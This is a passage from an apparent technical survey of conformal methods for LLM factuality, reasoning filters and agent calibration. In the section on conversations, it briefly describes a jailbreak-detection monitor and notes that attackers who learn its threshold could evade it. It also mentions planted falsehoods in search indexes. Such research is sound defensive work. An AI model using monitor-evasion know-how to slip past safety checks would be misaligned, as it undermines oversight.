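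The other example is a biography of the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar. The program deleted the claim that Kumar had polio as a child, but the merged text still says he took up sport "despite his condition", without saying what the condition was. Calibration cannot detect either problem, because the labels apply to separate sub-claims, not to what the merged text implies.

Replacing a doubtful claim with a vaguer one loses less information than deleting it. Mohri and Hashimoto's theory allows replacement, as the Lincoln example shows, but their program only deletes. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) have the model write increasingly vague versions of each doubtful claim. "Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897" might become "in July 1897", then "in 1897". The model also generates a confidence score for each version, and the program keeps the most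 specific version that scores above a threshold, or deletes the claim if none does.

Goren and colleagues compared rewriting with deletion on five models and two sets of prompts. They measured the error rate among the remaining claims at every level of retained information. Rewriting lowered the average error rate across those levels by up to 36% compared with deletion. They estimated how much information a claim carries from how many people or things it could describe. For example, "born in London" carries more information than "born in England" because it fits fewer people.

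*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) also rewrites uncertain claims in less specific terms. It reports the same trade-off between factuality and detail, and trains a model to adjust the level of detail in its answers.

### Steps that depend on each other

Each line in a biography can be true or false by itself, but a line in a proof usually depends on earlier lines. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives an example from the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, where the step "p² is even" is justified only if the text keeps the earlier step "p² = 2q²".

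Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, found this problem in filtered maths solutions. In one, GPT-4 writes the slope of a line in two ways and continues, "Setting these equal gives". The original method deletes the second expression, although it was correct, and keeps the sentence that refers to it. No remaining claim is false, but a reader can't follow the argument.

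They therefore require coherent factuality: each step must follow from the steps kept before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. Their method works like this:

1. GPT-4o draws a graph of the solution, with an arrow from each step to the steps that rely on it.
2. Each step gets a risk score, based on how rarely it recurs in five other solutions.
3. For each possible threshold, the program keeps the steps with risk at or below it, then removes any step that has lost one it relies on, directly or indirectly.
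4. On calibration problems, the program finds the risk level at which the first incoherent or false version appears. The conformal quantile then sets the threshold for new problems.

A step's risk score can also account for later steps. One version averages the step's own risk with the median risk of all the steps that depend on it, on the theory that reliable conclusions are evidence for their premises. For example, a step with a risk of 0.6 gets a score of 0.4 if the steps that depend on it have a median risk of 0.2.

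The guarantee that a solution is coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α holds even if the graph is poor. If GPT-4o misses a dependency, some calibration solutions turn out incoherent, and the threshold becomes stricter to compensate. However, the guarantee requires people to judge the filtered solutions directly. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried labels that take less work to collect but assume that the graph is right. On the MATH problems, thresholds set with these labels still met the target when people checked the results directly.

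At 90% coherent factuality, the method kept close to 80% of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, which ignores dependencies between claims, missed its targets under this stricter standard. Treating every step of the solution as dependent on all the earlier ones led to more deletions at most targets.

Coherent fragments were also more useful as a starting point. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. Here are the error rates of the completed solutions:

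| Error target for the filter | Original solution | Completed after independent deletion | Completed after coherent deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 28% | 17% | 11% |
| 15% | 28% | 19% | 14% |

The guarantee covers the fragment but not the steps the model adds afterwards. The problems came from Mohri and Hashimoto's set of 50, so differences of a few points mean little, though the gap in the first row is large.

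The method needs an argument with a clear structure. For biographies, GPT-4o's graphs were nonsensical and contained loops. GPT-4o also did poorly on long solutions, where a reliable graph would be most valuable.

### Keeping the opening steps

A simpler way to respect dependencies is to keep a solution up to some point and discard the rest. Each step relies only on earlier ones, so this keeps everything the remaining steps depend on without requiring a dependency graph. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called CROP, which gives every step a risk score and keeps only the steps before the first one whose score exceeds a threshold λ. CROP fails on a solution if any step it keeps is labelled as wrong.

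Raising λ never shortens the opening, so it never reduces failures, and conformal risk control applies. CROP chooses the largest λ that conformal risk control allows for an error target α. The kept opening then contains a labelled error with probability at most α, averaged over calibration sets and new problems.

In one example, a boy with 90 trading cards loses 8 and buys 14. The first two steps of the solution correctly count the original cards and the remaining water-type cards, but the third omits the 8 lost cards and gives a new total of 104. The third step's risk score is 0.47, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP keeps only the first two. The wrong final answer, 31%, has a risk score of almost zero, presumably because it follows from the steps before it. A filter that judged each step separately by these scores would have kept it. When a model continued from the two certified steps,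 it reached the correct total of 96 cards and the correct answer, 33%.

Cheung and colleagues compared CROP with a method that keeps either the whole solution or none of it, at the same 5% error target. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, CROP kept 82% of the steps and the other method kept 78%, a difference within the margin of error. On a set of arithmetic problems, the figures were 97% and 96%. On both sets, CROP stopped closer to the first labelled error than the other method did. It kept nothing for 6.4% of the GSM8K solutions but kept at least one step of every arithmetic solution.

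They then had four models finish the problems and compared CROP's openings with three alternatives: the question alone, the full solution, and the all-or-nothing version. CROP gave the highest accuracy in five of eight combinations of model and dataset, by 1 to 5.5 percentage points. In the other three, it trailed the best alternative by about a point. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with CROP on both datasets. A Llama model had written the original solutions, and Cheung and colleagues suggest that Llama tends to repeat its own mistakes when they appear in its context.

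When the original solution was wrong, cutting it at or before the first error raised the models' accuracy by about 20 points over showing them the full solution. If the part they were shown included an error, they did 20 points worse than with the question alone. Keeping an error therefore does much more harm than losing a few steps, which favours a strict target when another model will continue the work.

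CROP discards more than necessary when an argument has separate branches. If step 2 contains a mistake in a side calculation, CROP deletes every later step, including those that never use the result. Coherent factuality could keep those steps. CROP also needs step-by-step labels for the calibration solutions, at least up to the first error, and it certifies only that the opening steps it keeps agree with those labels.

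### Correcting steps during generation

Both methods run only after the model has written a full solution. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the control during generation, using an estimate learned from data of how risky a whole group of connected steps is.

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, go further and replace faulty steps. After the model writes each step, their system checks it against fixed rules, such as conservation of energy and consistency of units. A neural network judges whether the step follows from the verified ones, and another check compares the text with any formulas or pictures. The system weights the resulting risk scores and takes the highest. If that score is too high, the model writes a new step from the verified context. The system then applies a conformal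 threshold to the graph of steps, as in coherent factuality. The guarantee holds only if the calibration solutions go through the same checks and rewrites as the new ones.

On PhyX, a set of physics problems with pictures, the system was 50.1% accurate, and 91.7% of its output was scientifically valid. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model without these checks, scored 49.8% on accuracy and 82.1% on validity, so the improvement was almost entirely in validity. Each problem took an average of 53 seconds and more than 16 rounds of checking.

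These results are weak evidence for the full design. A version without the dependency graph did better on both accuracy (53.1%) and validity (92.1%). The paper gives GPT-4's accuracy on PhyX as 43.5% in one place and 45.8% in another. Much of its theory restates that of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, and its account of a failed trial on biographies matches theirs almost word for word. On the MATH problems, Mo and colleagues report 48.9% accuracy for their system and 69.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini without such checks.

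## Topics, rare subjects and changed data: where an average guarantee falls short

Conformal guarantees hold on average over questions, so a system can meet its target overall and still do badly on one kind of question. Suppose a system deletes doubtful claims from long answers and aims to leave no false claim in 90% of them. It succeeds on 98% of answers about common subjects but only 58% of answers about rare ones, and rare subjects make up a fifth of the questions. The overall rate is then

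0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%.

The system meets its overall target exactly, but someone who asks mainly about little-known people will find a false claim in about two out of five answers.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of questions. If rare subjects rose to 60% of the questions, only 74% of the answers from the same system, with the same threshold, would be free of false claims.

### Why a guarantee for every question is impossible

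A separate 90% guarantee for each question would solve both problems, but without assumptions about the data it would make prediction sets useless. Vovk (2012) showed in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that, for almost any question that never repeats, each possible answer would have to be in the set with probability at least 90%. With four options, the set would hold at least 3.6 on average, which is no better than choosing options at random. For numerical answers, the set would be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

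Unless we assume that similar questions behave alike, only earlier copies of a question give any information about its answer. Vovk notes that when a question repeats, a program can calibrate on those copies alone. A 90% target requires at least nine copies. This is little help with factual questions, because a developer who has nine labelled copies of a question with a fixed answer can look up the answer. If we instead assume that the data vary smoothly from one input to the next, guarantees for individual inputs are possible, but only in the limit of unlimited data.

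In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve. In their example, a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients on average but might never be right for patients under 25. One way to rule this out is to require the target coverage, 1 − α, in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to meet this requirement is to aim for coverage of 1 − αδ overall. For 90% coverage in every group that includes at least a fifth of the questions, the overall target would be 98%. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 10% of it.

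The crude method is inefficient, but Barber and colleagues proved that no other method can do essentially better. This is because the guarantee must hold for every group, including arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common. A developer who names a limited set of groups in advance can do much better, by an amount that depends on how rich that set is.

The simplest way to get a guarantee for each group is to compute a separate threshold for each one. Vovk proved that this is valid for any categories fixed before calibration, but it is imprecise for small groups. If 20 of 100 calibration answers are about rare subjects, the true success rate for rare subjects varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about six percentage points. With a single threshold set on all 100 answers, the standard deviation of the overall success rate is about three points.

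### Thresholds that depend on the prompt

Separate thresholds are also hard to set when groups overlap. If a question is about a medicine, comes from a particular website and concerns a rare disease, few calibration examples will share all three features. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) handles this by using quantile regression to fit a threshold that varies with the prompt.

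In conformal factuality, each calibration answer has a score S, the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. Quantile regression replaces the single threshold computed from these scores with a formula:

g(x) = β₁ · φ₁(x) + … + β_d · φ_d(x)

Each feature φ can mark a group, with the value 1 for prompts in the group and 0 for the rest. The program chooses the coefficients β that minimise the total "pinball" loss over the calibration answers. For one answer, this loss is

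(1 − α) · (S − g(x)) if S is above g(x), and α · (g(x) − S) if it is below.

With α = 10%, a threshold that is too low therefore adds nine times as much loss as one that is too high by the same amount. In a group with 20 answers, raising the threshold slightly adds 0.1 times the increase to the loss for each score below the threshold and subtracts 0.9 times the increase for each score above it. With 18 scores below and 2 above, the two effects cancel, since 0.1 × 18 = 0.9 × 2, so about 10% of the group's answers still contain a false claim when the loss is at its minimum. Each group has its own coefficient, so the same balance holds in all of them at once, even if they overlap.

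The fit must also include the new prompt, whose score nobody knows. The program tries possible values for that score, refits the formula for each, and uses the highest value that does not exceed its own fitted threshold. After a small random adjustment that makes the result exact, the guarantee is

P(no false claim remains | the prompt is in G) = 1 − α, for every listed group G.

This still averages over calibration sets, and it covers only the groups that the developer listed.

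Cherian and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the biographies, GPT-4o split them into claims, and a language model checked the claims against Wikipedia passages. The researchers grouped people by how many views their pages had in January 2023. About a fifth had fewer than 1,000. With a single threshold, filtered biographies of little-known people were substantially less likely to meet the standard. Fitted thresholds brought the error rate close to the target at every level of popularity by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

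The standard was lenient, because a biography passed if it had at most three false claims. A stricter standard would have left little text, because the claim scores were only weakly related to the truth. Even with equal error rates, users are not served equally, since someone who asks about an obscure person now gets a shorter answer instead of a less reliable one.

### A level that adapts to the prompt

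Filtering can delete most of an answer. When asked "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", GPT-3.5-Turbo replied that doctors typically recommend the vaccine from age 50, that it takes two doses two to six months apart, that people should receive it once in their lifetime, and that it is best to consult a healthcare provider. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, at a fixed 90% level, deletes nearly all of this. Cherian and colleagues' program keeps almost the whole reply, but at a level of only 63%.

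They call this level-adaptive conformal prediction. It works as follows:

1. On separate data, fit a function that predicts, from the prompt and the reply, the highest level at which the filter would still keep at least 70% of the claims.
2. Give each calibration answer its own level, and use the matching α in its pinball loss.
3. Fit the thresholds by quantile regression as before, with extra features that mark which range the level falls in, such as 60% to 65%.
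4. Filter the new reply and show its level to the user.

If I is a range of levels and G a group of prompts, the guarantee is

P(no false claim | level in I, prompt in G) = average level among prompts in G with levels in I.

This makes the stated levels calibrated within each group. For example, among medication questions with levels between 60% and 65%, 60% to 65% of the filtered replies contain no false claim. The 63% for the shingles reply is an average over similar prompts, not a probability for that specific question, and it leaves more than a one-in-three chance of a false claim in medical advice. The method gives the reader a usable warning where a fixed level would have left almost nothing to read, but it does not make the reply safer.

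Better claim scores are the only way to keep more text at the same level. Cherian and colleagues combined four existing scores, including how often a claim recurs in other samples and the model's own estimate of whether it is true. They chose the weights by gradient descent, adjusting them in small steps to increase the number of claims kept. This requires knowing how the threshold moves when the weights change. Quantile regression makes this possible because its solution passes exactly through a few of the calibration scores, so the threshold is a linear function of those scores. They also replaced the abrupt choice between keeping and deleting a claim with a smooth function.

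The program applies the group guarantee at each step of this training. Without it, a score tuned only for short outputs can concentrate its errors in some groups. In a test on simulated data, an earlier method that ignored groups sometimes produced shorter prediction intervals, but its coverage was extremely poor where the data were most variable.

The medical experiments used four sets of health questions. Each of 100 random splits had 2,354 questions for calibration and 500 for testing. At a fixed 90% level, the learned scores raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. With adaptive levels, most replies kept at least 70% of their claims, and the levels ranged from about 50% to 85%. The true rates closely matched the stated ones.

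Those rates depend on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which decided whether a reference answer supported each claim. It also wrote the replies, and language models wrote some of the reference answers. Only 201 of the questions had answers that physicians wrote as a gold standard.

### Calibrating on one model and testing on another

Group guarantees also hold when the mix of questions changes. If common and rare subjects each have their own 90% guarantee, the average stays at 90% whatever share of the questions each makes up. Cherian and colleagues extend this to other shifts that a developer can describe in advance. But a separate threshold for each topic does not help if the answers within a topic change, as they may when a company replaces its model.

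Chen and colleagues tested this in a study, published in March 2026, of conformal factuality with retrieval-augmented generation, where the model receives reference documents along with the question. They supplied a reference text meant to be sufficient for each question, so that they could separate the filter's failures from those of a search engine. The tasks were biographies of 601 people, about 1,000 competition maths problems and 1,000 Google searches. GPT-5 nano split the answers into claims and labelled the claims.

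In the main test of changed data, Qwen3-4B wrote the answers. One threshold came from 50 held-out questions that Qwen3-4B also answered, and another from Mohri and Hashimoto's calibration data, which GPT-4 wrote and people labelled. With the threshold from the GPT-4 data, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was large on the maths problems.

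Some scoring programs that check whether the reference text entails a claim met the target despite the mismatch, but they did so by deleting many more true claims. They were also not reliably robust, because they behaved differently when Llama-3.2-3B or a small SmolLM2 model wrote the answers.

It is unclear how much of the drop came from switching models, because the experiment changed other things too. GPT-4 had answered without reference texts, and human labellers may be stricter or more lenient than GPT-5 nano. Still, the results show that a threshold is specific to the whole procedure used to calibrate it, including the prompt, the model, the program that splits claims and the labeller. A developer who changes any of these should recalibrate.

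Chen and colleagues also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods, keeping only those that a language model classified as text it might have written itself. The share of answers without false claims dropped sharply as falsehoods increased. The test is harsh because it uses falsehoods selected to be convincing, but a malicious document in a search index could have a similar effect.

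When a quarter of the test claims were false replacements, adding 10% falsehoods to the calibration answers was not enough, but adding 25% or 50% brought the results back towards the target. At those levels, the threshold became so strict that far more answers were empty.

Chen and colleagues also calculate sufficient correctness using only the answers that contained enough to answer the question before filtering. This separates the filter's removal of useful text from the model's own failures on other questions. If 80 answers were sufficient before filtering and 60 remain sufficient afterward, for example, the measure is 75%.

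### Retrieval in several steps

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from September 2026, studied systems that search up to three times and use what they find to write the next query, so an early error can affect all the later evidence. The study used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on three sets of questions. Before filtering, the evidence fully supported between 56% and 76% of the answers. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to between 95.8% and 97.2%, counting empty answers as supported.

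The design made that success almost certain. Each set had only 60 questions, which the program split at random 100 times into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. Random halves of one fixed set are exchangeable no matter how many searches each answer involved. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, the rank argument gives an expected success rate of about 30/31, or 96.8%, which matches the study's result.

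The filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and 10% to 51% of answers kept any claims. For GPT-4o-mini on Google searches, raising the target from 90% to 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from 32% to 10%, but the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported did not improve (74% before and 72% after). Only about three answers per test set were non-empty at the higher target, so this comparison is very uncertain. On trivia questions, the same change raised the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported from 90% to 95%.

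The scoring rule may explain part of the difference. It multiplies each document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and the claim's score is the highest result across all the documents. A false claim can therefore score well if its wording is similar to that of a relevant document. As a result, filtering out low-scoring claims removes off-topic claims more reliably than false ones.

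### Refusing questions that look unfamiliar

A system could check whether each new question resembles the calibration data and refuse those that do not. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, do this with a conformal p-value, the same kind of number that Conformal Alignment uses to select answers. They measure the model's uncertainty u about each question by the entropy of its possible answers, and compute

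p = (1 + number of calibration questions with uncertainty of at least u) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of calibration questions. If only 2 of 99 calibration questions are as uncertain as the new one, p is 3/100. The system refuses the question if p is below a chosen level, such as 5%. A stricter version counts a calibration question only if its own prediction set, built from the other calibration questions, contains the right answer.

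The main experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Wang and colleagues calibrated on psychology questions with a target miss rate of 28%. On maths questions, the prediction sets missed the right answer 83% of the time. After a screening test removed unfamiliar questions, the miss rate fell to 15%.

The improvement comes from answering far fewer questions. If both figures describe the same prediction sets, at most a fifth of the maths questions can have passed the test, because a larger share would have put the original miss rate below 83% even if every refused question had been a miss. Refusing most maths questions is reasonable for a system calibrated on psychology, but it does not make the system better at maths.

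The formula responds only to unusually high uncertainty. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of zero, so p is 1 and the question passes. The same happens when the facts change after calibration. If a country elects a new president, the model may name the old one as confidently as before.

Because the test checks one question at a time, it can also miss a moderate shift across many questions. Suppose every new question is more uncertain than 80% of the calibration questions. Each then has a p-value of about 0.2 and passes, although the group is clearly different. A test on the whole batch could detect this. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the original guarantee applies. Wang and colleagues leave measuring the size of the shift and adjusting for it to future work.

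### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, each question depends on the replies before it. Agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, face situations that also depend on their own earlier actions.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, list guarantees for agents among the field's open problems. They argue that applying split conformal prediction separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole run, just as prediction sets for single tokens give no guarantee for a whole answer.

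Their experiments suggest that step-by-step confidence is a poor guide. They gave Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions. It answered 73% to 79% of the single questions correctly, depending on the condition, but got all four right in only 29% to 42% of the chains. Multiplying its stated confidences gave a predicted success rate of 65% to 91% for whole chains. In a simulated environment with up to 50 steps, two other models stated an average confidence above 84% in the action that was their first mistake. They often recovered, but fewer than one in ten of those runs succeeded, because recovering used up the remaining steps.

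Like an average over topics, an average over steps can hide failures. In 300 runs of an agent that searched for answers, Lin and colleagues compared the stated chance of final success with the actual rate. After the first step, the agent was underconfident, with a stated chance of 49% and an actual rate of 66%. Among the 29 runs that reached a fifth step, it was overconfident, with a stated chance of 56% and an actual rate of 28%. Pooling the steps hides much of this miscalibration.

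Defenders of conformal methods accept that separate guarantees for each step do not combine into a guarantee for the whole run. They argue that each run should be treated as one example, just as a whole answer, rather than a token, can be. Complete runs are exchangeable if questions arrive independently and the same system handles each one from the beginning.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, built a method on this idea for systems that search several times before answering. At each turn, the model writes 15 answers, and the program groups them by meaning and stops early if they agree enough. The final prediction set contains every sufficiently common answer from the completed turns. If the program reaches the last turn without stopping, it adds "Can't Answer" to the set.

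If the method stops early when no right answer has appeared, the set contains neither a right answer nor "Can't Answer". The method therefore divides the permitted error among the turns and calibrates a stopping threshold for each. It aims to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains the right answer if the model would produce one in any turn, and "Can't Answer" otherwise.

Zhou and colleagues tested three models on five question datasets, with at most three turns and 300 calibration questions per dataset. Coverage met or exceeded the target in nearly all cases. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 1.8 turns on one dataset, while GPT-4o-mini always used all three on questions from Google searches. The size of the answer sets varied even more. GPT-4o-mini's sets averaged two answers for trivia questions, but Qwen3.5-9B's averaged 43 for one dataset of multi-step questions, which is too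 many to be useful.

These results support the argument that dependence within a run need not break the guarantee. In theory, though, the final scores of calibration and new questions are not strictly exchangeable, because the method sets the stopping thresholds and the final threshold on the same questions. With 300 questions, the effect is probably small.

*From Debate to Decision* (2026) builds prediction sets from debates among several models. Its guarantee holds for each round separately, provided the round is chosen in advance. A developer can decide beforehand to use the set from the third round, but would need a further correction to stop at whichever round first gives a single answer.

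Conversations with people are harder, since the user's next message depends on what the system shows. *Conf-Guard* (2026), which aims to detect attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, treats each whole conversation as one example. It limits the chance of halting a conversation later than the last acceptable turn. Because halting doesn't change anything that came before, recorded conversations remain representative up to the point where the system would have stopped them.

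When a filter deletes claims from every reply, users see shorter replies and will ask different questions, so conversations recorded without the filter no longer represent those that happen with it. The developer would have to collect new conversations with the filter running. A system that only halts conversations avoids this problem, but an attacker who learns its threshold can change tactics, and the new attacks would not be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

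The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Whole-run calibration suits a research assistant that starts afresh with each question, but not an agent that keeps a memory between tasks or works in an environment its earlier runs have changed. Lin and colleagues suggest borrowing from methods for sequential data, which adjust the threshold as errors come in, but they warn that agents are a harder case because an agent's own actions change the data.

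Whole-run calibration also takes a lot of work, because a run of 50 steps counts as one example. Collecting 300 examples requires 300 complete runs and a judgement on each. Some runs cannot be repeated to measure how much the outcome varies, because an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file has changed the conditions for the next attempt.
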